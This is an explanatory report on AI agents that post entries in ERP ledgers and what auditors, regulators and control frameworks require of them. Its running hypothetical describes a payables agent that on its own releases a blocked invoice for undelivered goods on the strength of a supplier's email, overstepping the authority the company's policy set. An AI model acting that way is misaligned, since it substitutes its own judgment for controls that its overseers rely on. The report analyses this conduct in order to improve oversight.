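# AI agents that post transactions in ERP systems, and what internal audit can see of them

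## What does an AI agent do inside an ERP system?

A company uses an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system to record and run its purchasing, sales, payroll and accounts. SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Workday sell the best-known ERP systems, and all four now market AI agents with them. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal. In a finance department, the goal may be to enter a supplier's invoice in the books or to close the accounts for the month. Some agents only read and advise, but a company's auditors are most concerned with those that write to the accounts themselves.

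### The ledger and the people who check it

The core of an ERP system is the ledger, which holds the company's accounts and every entry that has changed them. Each entry has two sides of equal value. When $1,000 of goods arrive from a supplier, the stock account goes up by $1,000, and so does an account of what the company owes. Posting means recording an entry in the ledger so that it counts in the accounts. A clerk can change or delete a draft invoice, but after it is posted, most systems allow a correction only through a second entry that reverses the first.

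Employees log in to the ERP system under their own names. Bank interfaces and payroll programs have for decades posted entries through service accounts, which are logins made for software (SAP administrators often call them "technical users"). An agent can also use a service account, or it can work within an employee's permissions, and that choice affects whose name appears on the entry.

Internal audit is the part of a company that independently checks its controls and reports to the board's audit committee. The external auditor is an outside firm that gives shareholders an opinion on whether the annual accounts are fair, so it can pass over an error too small to mislead a reader of those accounts. Internal auditors often have to look into even small errors, because they check whether the company's procedures work, and a small error may be the first sign that a procedure is failing.

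Much of what both kinds of auditor check in purchasing is segregation of duties, the rule that no single actor may start, approve, carry out and conceal a transaction. For example, the employee who adds a new supplier to the system should not also release payments to it. Before the company pays, the three-way match compares the purchase order, the record of goods received and the supplier's invoice, so that the company pays for what it ordered and received. The match depends on IT general controls, which are the controls over access, changes and operation of the systems used to produce the accounts. Without them, a clerk could loosen the matching rules, let a false invoice through and then restore the rules.

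### One invoice, step by step

A hypothetical manufacturer orders 4,000 units of a machine part at $12.00 each, or $48,000. Its warehouse records receiving 3,900. The supplier then emails an invoice for 4,000 units at $12.05, or $48,200.

The agent first extracts fields such as supplier, order number, quantity, price and tax from the PDF. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes how one commercial agent does this in Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for smaller companies. The agent watches a mailbox, pulls the text out of each attached invoice and looks for the supplier by tax registration number, then by similarity of name and address. If exact matching fails, it can run an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. It then suggests a ledger account for each line.

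The next step is matching. Companies set tolerances so that nobody spends an hour on a difference of a few cents. Sage Intacct's accounting software has such thresholds, and the company's example of a mismatch worth showing to a person is an item ordered at $5 but billed at $8. The hypothetical manufacturer allows differences of 1% on price and 2% on quantity.

| | Order | Received | Invoice | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
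|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $12.00 | n/a | $12.05 | 0.4% above the order | 1% | Pass |
| Quantity | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 2.6% above the receipt | 2% | Fail |

The quantity check fails, so the ERP system blocks the invoice. In this example, the block stops both posting and payment, though some systems post such an invoice immediately and block only the payment. Without an agent, the invoice would wait for someone in accounts payable to call the warehouse. This agent has access to the mailbox, where it finds a message from the supplier saying that the last 100 units will arrive tomorrow. It treats the message as a sufficient explanation and releases the block.

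The agent in the example acts autonomously, but a more cautious design was available. The product page for SAP's *Invoicing Assistant* lists an agent that detects a missing goods receipt and prompts the people who should have recorded it. It also lists an agent that either handles exceptions autonomously or guides a user through the options.

Validation covers what the match leaves out: whether the supplier is on file, the invoice is a duplicate, the tax is right, and the accounting period is still open. The invoice passes every check, so the agent posts it. The entry adds $48,200 to what the company owes the supplier. On the other side, $48,000 goes to a clearing account that links receipts to invoices, and $200 goes to price differences. The receipt of 3,900 units had already put $46,800 on the opposite side of the clearing account, so $1,200 remains there for 100 units that the company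 has been billed for but has not received.

When the invoice falls due, the ERP system adds it to the payment proposal, the list of invoices for the next payment run. In many companies a manager still approves that list. Software vendors are automating this stage as well. Taylor (2026), in *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*, reports the launch of SAP Pay, a service that can execute and reconcile a supplier payment automatically once a person or software has approved the invoice.

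If the truck comes the next day, the agent has saved a phone call and the supplier gets its money on time. If it never comes, the company has paid $1,205 for goods it didn't receive. The sum is trivial, and an auditor would care more about how the agent came to release the block, because the agent may handle thousands of invoices the same way.

### What the email decision changes

A matching rule compares two numbers and blocks the invoice if it exceeds the receipt by more than 2%, whatever is in the email. The same three documents always produce the same result, and anyone can predict that result by reading the rule's settings.

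Robotic process automation, the previous wave of office automation, has the same property. It uses scripts that imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes. Help Net Security's *AWS gives its ERP agent deny-by-default rules and a separate identity* (2026) recounts that these scripts broke as soon as a screen layout changed. Their behavior was still repeatable. A script could have released the block on the 100 missing units only if a programmer had written an instruction to do so, and it would then have released every block that matched the instruction.

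Accounts differ on how far agents depart from this. Joshua Greenbaum of Enterprise Applications Consulting, interviewed for TechTarget's *How agentic AI can transform ERP for your business*, calls them the next iteration of the same effort to streamline processes and take people out of them. Nikkei Business' *AIの真価は、組織を変えてこそ発揮される 「Autonomous Finance」を経営の武器に*, which SAP sponsored, contrasts software that repeats a predefined procedure with an agent that analyses the situation and makes a judgement under the company's rules. Greenbaum is right about the purpose of agents, but SAP's description better explains how they work, as the email shows.

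The agent decided on the spot that a promised delivery counts as a delivery, which nobody at the manufacturer had decided. It relied on free text from outside the ERP system that came from the supplier, the one party with an interest in being paid early. The three-way match is valuable because the company's own warehouse, not the supplier, records what arrived. Here the agent accepted the supplier's word in place of the warehouse's record. A hurried clerk might well have done the same, but a manager could ask the clerk why and tell them to stop.

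An agent may make different decisions from the same input because a language model's output is probabilistic, as Help Net Security notes in describing an Amazon Web Services (AWS) framework for agents that work on SAP systems. AWS tries to reduce this variation with controlled model settings, structured prompts, answers grounded in approved procedures, run-time limits and cross-checks by other agents. These measures should help, but they do not make the agent as predictable as a rule that compares two numbers.

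SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, conceded the point about language models at the company's October conference but argued that SAP's own agents avoid the problem. According to Taylor, Klein reasoned that these agents operate inside deterministic application workflows, with the same data, rules and audit trail as the applications themselves. His argument holds for the posting itself, because a properly configured ERP system will refuse an entry that does not balance or is dated in a closed period, whoever submits it. But releasing a blocked invoice is also a legitimate step in the workflow, and the workflow determines only who may release it and how, not whether this email was a good enough reason.

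Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes a different approach to part of the problem. Users write their operating procedures in ordinary language, and an assistant converts them into rules for filling in missing fields and parameters for detecting anomalies. The system then applies these to incoming invoices. If an invoice fails an anomaly check, the system holds it until a person cancels it, corrects it or overrides the flag. The language model still reads the documents, but much of its judgement on compliance happens during set-up, when someone can inspect the result before the system uses it on any invoice. A suitable check, if switched on, would have stopped the invoice for 4,000 units regardless of the email.

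### Built into the ERP system, or connected to it

A built-in agent comes from the ERP vendor and runs inside the vendor's software. TechTarget describes the argument that this keeps the agent under control, because an agent that never leaves the transactional system inherits its existing permissions and audit trails. SAP (2026) makes the same argument for its assistants, which coordinate groups of agents and act within established authorizations. The customer has no connectors to maintain, but has to wait for the vendor's releases, and the agents have more information about the vendor's own products than about other software.

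Connected agents come from outside the ERP system and reach it through an interface. The argument for them is that the explanation for a blocked invoice is seldom all in one place. The order may be in SAP, the delivery date in a carrier's portal and the supplier's explanation in someone's inbox. The AWS framework uses a single agent that picks the written procedure for the exception and follows it across all the systems involved. Help Net Security reports that one global manufacturer applied it to more than $250 million of custom tooling purchases, spread over more than a thousand open purchase orders. A smaller offering, Boomi's *SAP Invoice Exception Management Agent* (2026), built by the consultancy Jade Global, resolves invoices that have failed SAP's three-way match or routes them to a person.

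Someone must maintain the agent's connectors and decide what it may do in the systems they reach. AWS puts a gateway in front of SAP that blocks everything the customer has not expressly allowed. For example, a customer can write a rule that lets the agent read any purchase order but post journal entries only below $50,000. The business team owns the procedures and can change how the agent handles an exception by editing a document, with no programmer involved. Because such an edit can alter what reaches the ledger, the document should be under the same change controls as program code.

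The two designs are starting to merge, because ERP vendors are letting outside agents connect to their systems. Microsoft's interface for Dynamics 365, its ERP system for larger companies, uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to data and tools. An agent can use the interface to create, update and delete records, open forms, fill in fields, press buttons, and call code that the customer has prepared. Microsoft says an agent can perform nearly any function available to a human user. The agent runs under an account whose security role determines which menus, fields and actions it can see, and the system rejects calls to anything else. By default, only two agent platforms have access, both of them Microsoft's, and an administrator must add any other to a list. Agents cannot use several administrative forms at all, including those for assigning roles to users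 and configuring segregation of duties.

An outside agent can be subject to the ERP system's own permission checks, just as a built-in agent is. Where the agent runs therefore matters less to an auditor than what its role allows it to do, such as posting supplier invoices.

### What the agents can post in late 2026

Vendors use "autonomous" for very different amounts of authority. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting software company Aptitude Software, distinguishes four levels: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal entry for a person to approve, and acting autonomously. Products exist at each level.

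Basware's *Matching Agent* recommends actions for a clerk to carry out. When an invoice fails to match on price or quantity, the agent explains why, shows the relevant lines of the order and the receipt, and suggests what to do next.

Microsoft's Payables Agent in Business Central prepares complete purchase invoices but, according to Microsoft, "never automatically posts invoices". A person must also approve creating a new supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft's release plan says the agent's matching of invoices to orders and receipts entered public preview in January 2026. *Dynamics 365 Wave 1 Puts Agentic AI at the Heart of ERP*, from ERP Today, describes an Account Reconciliation Agent in the larger Dynamics 365 Finance that compares the detailed ledgers with the general ledger and flags exceptions for human review. By August 2026, *Month-End Closing in Minutes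 with the Account Reconciliation Agent*, from the Microsoft partner AlfaPeople, also listed journal entries among the agent's tasks. The safeguard against automatic posting is therefore specific to the Payables Agent. Customers who connect another agent to Dynamics 365 and give it a posting role have no such safeguard unless they build one.

SAP's product pages describe the most automation. The Invoicing Assistant takes an invoice from capture to posting in S/4HANA, SAP's main ERP product, and schedules the payment with little or no human involvement. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* describes an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. SAP's *Financial Closing Assistant* describes month-end tasks that include posting journal entries and accruals (costs that belong to a period but have not yet been invoiced) and clearing open items (matching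 entries that settle each other). Customers set each agent's level of autonomy, so that it can "selectively perform journal posting, clearing, and analysis tasks", according to SAP's *Accounting and financial close*.

However, a feature described on a product page may not yet be available to customers. In May, SAP (2026) planned to make the Financial Closing Assistant generally available by the end of June. SAPinsider (2026) found that by July SAP was releasing the components one at a time. The release of the agent that orchestrates the close had moved to the end of September, for the public-cloud edition only, and the accruals agent was scheduled for the first quarter of 2027. According to SAP, the accruals agent calculates the amounts and gives accountants a pre-filled list of entries to review and confirm, which is drafting rather than posting. SAPinsider advised buyers to ask for release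 documentation and not to rely on roadmaps or product pages.

Some of it has since become available. An SAP manager told reporters in Tokyo on December 1 that general availability of the agents had begun at the end of October, and that customers in Japan were trying out five assistants and just under 20 agents. Mynavi News' *SAP、基幹業務向けAIエージェントを国内提供開始 月次決算業務はどう変わる？* (2026) reports on the event, which included a demonstration of a monthly close for 14 European group companies. A user told SAP's assistant, Joule, in ordinary language to reconcile the balances between the companies every morning, with €10,000 as the threshold between items to clear automatically and items to refer to a person. Joule asked who the approvers were and drafted a job that was barred from posting to closed periods, changing exchange rates or editing master data such as supplier records. Once the user had activated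 it, the job would run on schedule, working autonomously in the ledger within limits that a person had set once. This was only a demonstration, and several of the customers featured at SAP's conference in October were at an earlier stage. According to SAP's announcement, Novartis had recently launched a pilot of a sourcing assistant, and Morgan Foods was still laying the technical foundation.

Oracle's Payables Agent lets invoices without anomalies proceed through validation and towards payment, and stops the rest. As of release 26B, in 2026, customers had to request access to it. By October at least one customer had switched the agent on after moving to release 26C, and was asking on Oracle's user forum why some incoming invoices failed. Oracle's sources conflict on what its Ledger Agent does in the general ledger. Oracle's catalogue says the agent creates adjustment journals automatically,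 but *Ledger Agent for Agentic AI-Powered General Ledger Experience*, Oracle's documentation for 26B, is almost entirely about monitoring balances, answering questions and explaining variances. The documentation is the safer guide to what customers had in that release. A notice on Oracle's *ERP AI* forum announces a further set of capabilities, Fusion Claw, for the ledger application from release 26D.

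Workday describes agents much as the other three do, as software that decides on and does the work instead of only recording it. TechTarget reports this as a sales pitch, so it does not show that a Workday agent posts anything without a person's approval.

The research firm IDC found that 24% of organisations have agents in production in finance, and that finance respondents have introduced agents into 56% of their processes, according to the Cyprus Mail. Neither figure separates agents that draft transactions from agents that post them. Autonomous posting is probably much rarer than the use of agents in general, because many of the products stop at a draft and SAP and Oracle released the ones that go further only recently.

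Some of this work runs through AI that the ERP vendor didn't supply. Garner Health, an American company with close to 750 employees, keeps its books in Oracle's NetSuite and has four people in accounting. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, told The Daily Upside that everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close "is all really being generated through Claude", Anthropic's general-purpose model. An internal auditor who asked only which of the ERP vendor's agents the company had switched on could miss that work.

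## What must a company prove about the entries an agent posts?

US law applies the same rules to every ledger entry, whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent posted it. The main rules for public companies date from 1977 and 2002. Management has to be able to show that an entry reflects a real transaction of a kind management had authorized, and that the company's controls would probably have caught a serious error. The company's officers keep these duties even if the agent is the ERP vendor's product.

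### What the law asks of management

The older rules are the books-and-records provisions, which Congress added to the Securities Exchange Act through the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. A company must keep books that "accurately and fairly reflect" its transactions in reasonable detail. It must also have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance on four points:

- Transactions follow management's general or specific authorization.
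- The company records them in a way that permits proper accounts and keeps track of its assets.
- Nobody gets access to assets without management's authorization.
- Someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

"Reasonable" here means the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs.

Authorization is the hardest of these for an agent, as the hypothetical manufacturer's invoice shows. The agent released the invoice because of the supplier's email. The books are in fair order, since the clearing account correctly shows the $1,200 of goods billed but not received. Management also gave the agent a role that can release blocks, which is a sort of general authorization. But if the company's policy is to pay only for goods it has received, the role does not authorize paying $1,205 on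 a supplier's promise. The company would need a rule, approved beforehand, that covers what the agent did.

The books-and-records provisions set no minimum amount, so a pattern of such releases can count as evidence about the company's controls even if every payment is small.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify with every quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, the report is not misleading, and that they are responsible for the controls behind it and have evaluated them. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

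The company must also disclose any change during the quarter that has materially affected its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), or is reasonably likely to. ICFR means the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. Starting to use an agent that posts most supplier invoices could well be such a change.

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting is effective and to publish its conclusion. Under the SEC's rules, management must use a recognized control framework and keep documentation that reasonably supports the result. It can't call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement. A company can therefore fail the assessment even if its accounts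 contain no errors. A year of correct postings by an agent helps, but management also needs evidence that the controls would have stopped an incorrect one.

Section 404(b) also requires the independent auditor to evaluate ICFR separately, though the smallest companies are exempt, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the exemption to companies worth much more. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would qualify for the lighter regime, although they make up only about 6.5% of the total market value of publicly held shares. In *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of the SEC's current proposals in early 2027.

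Management at every public company would still have to assess its controls. But at the newly exempt companies, no outside auditor would have to give an opinion on the controls around a posting agent. Internal audit could then be the only independent party that tests those controls thoroughly.

### What the auditors need

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of US public companies. These auditors must understand how a company initiates, authorizes, processes, records and reports its transactions, as PCAOB staff guidance reiterates. If they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), they test whether each important control is well designed and worked in practice. They need more evidence where the risk is higher, and asking employees is never enough by itself.

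Auditors often use a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the ledger, using the company's own documents and systems, and question the people who do the work at each important step. In the manufacturer's case, the agent took the most important step when it accepted the email. Staff can explain how they set up the agent, but they can't say from their own knowledge why it accepted the email, so the auditor needs a record of what the agent read and did.

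A new paragraph in the PCAOB's evidence standard requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of information that a company received from outside and gives them in electronic form, such as a supplier's invoice. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), so for most companies 2026 is the first year it covers. If the company provides a table of prices and quantities that an agent extracted from PDF invoices, the agent is part of the process that the auditor has to understand.

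Two older PCAOB rules are also awkward to apply to agents. One allows auditors to re-test an automated control less often if it has not changed, which suits a fixed matching rule better than a language model. The other directs auditors to search journal entries for signs of fraud, such as an entry by someone who does not normally make them. That search depends on the user name attached to the entry.

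Internal auditors follow the Global Internal Audit Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose current version took effect in January 2025. These are professional rules, not law, although the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. The standards require an internal auditor to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient evidence, and to document the work well enough for another competent person to repeat it and reach the same result.

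An agent can meet this requirement even if it doesn't always make the same decision on the same invoice, because only the audit must be repeatable. But the auditor needs a saved copy of the material the agent used. Running the agent again may produce a different decision, and even an identical decision would not show how the agent reached the first one.

Under the IIA standards, internal auditors are also presumed to lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months. An auditor who ran the company's payables agent in the spring should therefore not audit it that autumn.

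### No AI-specific rule by December 2026

Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB has set detailed requirements for AI in financial reporting. As of November 2026, the PCAOB's public agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists no project for an AI standard. It does list research on how companies and auditors use new technology, and a fraud project that may take technology into account. PCAOB staff are also considering guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects the audit. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that the SEC now uses this term in place of "artificial intelligence", consistent with an executive order, and that the legal standards haven't changed.

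In a June speech, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI tools vary too much and change too fast for the staff to issue anything definitive (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He pointed companies to existing control frameworks and the SEC's own guidance on ICFR. He expected that the staff might issue reminders, mostly as questions, in the following months.

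Dusza asked whether management knows which outside systems contain AI, and what assurance it gets from their suppliers. In the past, only a small group of people could change the systems behind the accounts. Companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment with AI, so Dusza also asked how often management updates its risk assessment during the year. An annual review of ERP settings could miss work such as the monthly close that Garner Health's finance team runs through Claude.

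Auditors could still face enforcement even though there is no specific rule. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB created a Super Intelligence Unit in its enforcement division on November 10. Until the board adopts a new rule, any case the unit brings against an auditor will have to rest on the general standards.

Many auditors outside the United States follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which in November published the first of four guides on AI. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes the guide as non-authoritative, with no new requirements. The guide covers the tools that audit firms use themselves, so it is of little help with a client's payables agent.

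### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The most detailed guidance for companies comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, including the IIA. Most US public companies use COSO's 2013 framework for their section 404 assessment. The framework has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) applies all five to generative AI and explicitly includes agents. It has no legal force and does not amend the framework, but a company that ignores it should expect its auditors to ask why.

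COSO classifies AI by capability because product names change too quickly. It distinguishes eight types, and a single agent can have several. The table applies each type to the manufacturer's purchasing.

| COSO's capability type | What it could mean at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the price and quantity from the supplier's PDF |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting the supplier's part numbers into the company's own |
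| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching the invoice to the order and receipt, and posting it |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Searching the mailbox, releasing the block and sending the invoice on for payment |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Deciding whether a promised delivery is a good enough reason to pay |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning all invoices for duplicates |
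| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Finding and summarizing the policy on partial deliveries |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a clerk draft a reply to the supplier |

The classification determines which controls apply. For judgment, COSO calls for qualified people to review every material output. A company that classified the whole payables agent as transaction processing might set a careful threshold for matching and never notice that the agent was also making judgments about emails.

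COSO's main concern with automated transaction processing is that configuration errors will spread quickly through the accounts. The company should define who or what may post, and the people who configure the agent should not review its results. It should lock the settings and require more than one person to approve a change. COSO also wants a full audit trail for unattended postings, a written reason on the transaction whenever someone overrides the system, and periodic manual reconciliation. It also lists the risk of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. This could easily happen in a busy department, because loosening a threshold is the quickest way to shorten the queue of exceptions.

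The controls for orchestration cover how tasks are routed. An agent could send an invoice to an approver who also created the order, breaking segregation of duties without changing anyone's permissions. COSO recommends testing the routing on unusual cases, simulating changes before they go live, showing users why they received a task, and counting the conflicts that occur. In its example, an AI system sends audit papers to a junior employee because someone tagged the expertise fields wrongly, and the company adds a second check for high-risk work.

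Both sets of controls assume that the company has already separated duties in the ERP system. COSO expressly leaves that subject, along with other traditional IT general controls, to earlier guidance, but says those controls remain necessary. It also says little about how to decide which ERP roles an agent may hold together. A company that followed the new document closely but overlooked the earlier guidance could still let one agent both create suppliers and pay them.

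#### The auto-posting example

In COSO's example of automatic posting, a reconciliation agent posts a match to the ledger without human review only if its confidence score is above a threshold the company has validated and the item triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. To change the threshold, the company needs approval from several people and a logged record, and it must then sample later postings to confirm that they are still accurate. The company also monitors the model for changes in behavior.

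This design would have stopped the manufacturer's invoice, but only because of the second condition. The 2.6% shortfall exceeded the 2% tolerance, so it should count as a policy exception and go to a person whatever the agent's confidence score. The agent could correctly match the invoice to the order with 99% confidence, but that score doesn't measure whether the last 100 parts arrived.

The safeguard depends on whether the ERP system or the agent decides that an exception exists. A fixed rule in the ERP system would ignore the supplier's email. But if the agent is allowed to read the email and conclude that the exception no longer applies, the two conditions are no longer independent, and the company again relies on the agent's judgment. COSO does not specify which arrangement it means. It also gives no threshold and no method for validating one, so the company has to defend its own choice.

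#### Relying on the output, or doing the work again

Under COSO's guidance, how much evidence a company should keep depends on whether management relies on the AI. COSO's working definition is that management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In its example without reliance, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching on all the items or a sample and documents the review.

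A company can be relying on an agent even when a person approves its entries. If a manager approves 200 invoices a day because the agent has marked them as matched, both the manager and the company are relying on the agent. COSO then expects the same standard of evidence as for other ICFR controls. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show how the control was designed and operated. If the company doesn't rely on the agent, it may keep proportionately less.

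The contrasting example gives too much weight to sample checks. Suppose an agent matches 10,000 items and a clerk redoes 50 of them. Even if the agent got all 50 right, a random sample of that size can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an error rate of nearly 6%, or almost 600 wrong matches. The company still depends on the agent for the other 9,950 items, yet under COSO's wording it could call this non-reliance and keep less evidence. A cautious company would treat its use of the unchecked items as reliance.

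Under the same definition, management might instead let an agent post without review and rely on a different control, such as a monthly review in which accountants investigate every old balance in the clearing account. If the parts never came, that review would find the manufacturer's $1,200 without using anything the agent had produced. The review might be enough to support the accuracy of the accounts, but it would not show that anyone had authorized the payment, and it would take place after the money had been paid.

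A company also has to account for the entries an agent fails to post, as COSO's case of the "vanishing accrual" shows. A generative AI process recorded monthly expenses from past invoices. When one supplier switched to quarterly billing, the process missed the change and recorded nothing for the months between invoices. The accountants found the gap only when they compared the month's costs with what they expected. The gap delayed the close and led to an adjustment the next month. Testing the postings would not have revealed it, because every posted entry could have been correct. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had a controller review the accrual logic at each close.

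COSO lists several ways to gather evidence on an AI control: human review, tests on prepared cases, comparison with another model or a fixed algorithm, continuous monitoring, and outside validation. It also suggests that companies may have to redefine control failure, setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. This makes sense for a system whose output varies, and the law already requires only reasonable assurance. But under section 404, management must still conclude each year whether internal control is effective, so the ranges have to be tight enough to justify concluding that it is.

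### When the agent belongs to the ERP vendor

A company that uses cloud software can't test the vendor's controls itself, so it usually relies on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' financial reporting. The vendor describes its controls and their objectives, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Typical objectives are that only authorized staff can access customers' data and that the vendor tests and approves software changes before release. A "type 2" report also covers whether the controls worked over a past period, often six months to a year.

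KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not address all the risks of an agent inside the software. The vendor may cover the agent only under its control objectives for the whole ERP system, with no separate objective for the agent. Controls over access and software releases can work perfectly while the agent misreads invoices. KPMG adds that customers may have little ability to rely on the vendor's controls to ensure that the AI's output is reliable, and may be unable to see or influence important controls over the model. If another company supplies the model, the customer may need that company's report as well.

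For the manufacturer's blocked invoice, the vendor's auditor could test whether the software calculates a shortfall of 2.6% correctly and applies a 2% tolerance. But the auditor has never seen the manufacturer's mailbox or its policy on partial deliveries, and so can't give an opinion on whether this agent should have released this block. An auditor's report on the year to September 30 also contains no tests of an agent that the vendor released in October.

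KPMG, which sells both audits and advice on AI, bases its argument on how the reports work and cites no report that missed an agent's failure. The reasoning is persuasive, and a customer can easily check the point by seeing whether the control objectives in its own vendor's report mention the agent.

The customer is responsible for whatever the vendor's SOC 1 report leaves out. SOC 1 reports already list controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to be effective, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. KPMG expects companies to rely more on such controls, performed by people, as vendors build AI into their processes. For a payables agent, the customer would have to decide what the agent may post, test it on the company's own invoices, review its exceptions, and test it again after the vendor updates the model. KPMG also suggests that the customer ask whether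 the agent has its own user ID, because a shared service account can weaken the audit trail.

A vendor's AI certification is a poor substitute for this work. In a compliance brief on its Joule agents, SAP (2026) cites its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. KPMG considers such certifications useful for assessing a vendor, but says they generally don't address the specific risks in a process or its IT that matter for ICFR. SAP's certificate is evidence that the company manages its AI in an organized way, but an auditor could not use it to show that an agent matched the right invoice to the right order.

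These limits matter more when the agent comes from outside the ERP system. A SOC 1 report on NetSuite covers Oracle's controls, so it would give Garner Health no assurance about the work the company does through Anthropic's model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

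Posting supplier invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. SAP classifies its agents one feature at a time. The high-risk cases it has confirmed so far are mostly in SuccessFactors, its human resources software, where agents can help to rank candidates, evaluate performance and allocate tasks. SAP has not finished the assessment and expects more cases. It also warns that a customer's use of an otherwise exempt feature can make it high-risk. For example, a company that sells to consumers on credit could make an agent high-risk by letting it judge whether individual buyers are creditworthy.

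Even for those agents, the duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates will not move automatically if the technical standards are late. If a system is already on the market before its date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that a company installs in 2027 might therefore stay outside the logging rules for years, or come under them after a major update.

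The six-month minimum is also short for an annual audit. An auditor examining the 2028 accounts in February 2029 may want to know why an agent made an entry in January 2028, but a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could have deleted the relevant log in July 2028.

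## Whose name appears on an entry that an agent posts?

An ERP system attaches a user name to every entry, usually in a field called "created by". The name normally comes from the execution identity, the account under which the system runs an action and checks its permissions. When a clerk types in an invoice, that account is the clerk's own, so an auditor can see from the field who acted. An agent may run under the account of the person who asked for the work, a service account that other programs share, the account of the employee who built the agent, or an account of its own.

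### Four possible names on one invoice

Suppose Karen Holt, in accounts payable at the hypothetical manufacturer, asks the agent to work through the morning's invoices. Paul Dietz, a systems analyst, built the agent in the spring. The agent reads the supplier's email about the missing 100 parts, releases the block and posts the invoice for $48,200. The table shows how the invoice would look under each account.

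| Execution identity | "Created by" | Permissions that apply | What an auditor could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | KHOLT | Holt's | Holt read the email and decided to release the block |
| A shared service account | SVC_AP | The shared account's | A fixed interface posted the invoice, like thousands of others |
| The person who built the agent | PDIETZ | Dietz's | Dietz, who doesn't work in accounts payable, posted the invoice himself |
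| The agent | AP_AGENT_01 | The agent's, sometimes limited further by Holt's | Every entry under this name came from the same instructions and model |

If the agent runs under Holt's account, the company is using delegated access, in which an agent acts for a named person within that person's permissions. But an auditor who asks Holt why she accepted a promised delivery may learn that she never saw the email. Delegated access also spreads the agent's entries across the names of everyone who uses it. If ten clerks use the agent and it misjudges partial deliveries every time, the auditor sees a few odd invoices from each clerk and may not realize that they have a common cause.

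When an agent shares a service account with other software, the account name on an entry doesn't show which program posted it. The bank interface and the invoice scanner might also use SVC_AP. The account then needs permissions for all three, so the agent gets more than it needs. An auditor who knows SVC_AP as an old interface might test one of its entries and assume that the same fixed rule produced the rest.

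The builder's account is the most misleading. A search for entries by people who don't normally make them would pick out Dietz, perhaps for invoices posted at night or during his vacation. When Dietz leaves the company, the IT department should disable his account on his last day, but that could stop the agent, so somebody may be tempted to leave the account open.

An agent identity is an account issued to one agent, with its own permissions and log entries. The auditor can list everything AP_AGENT_01 posted and compare it with what the company allowed it to post. AWS's framework for SAP gives its agent such an identity. But the name stays the same when someone rewrites the agent's instructions or the vendor changes the model, so two entries under it may have come from effectively different agents.

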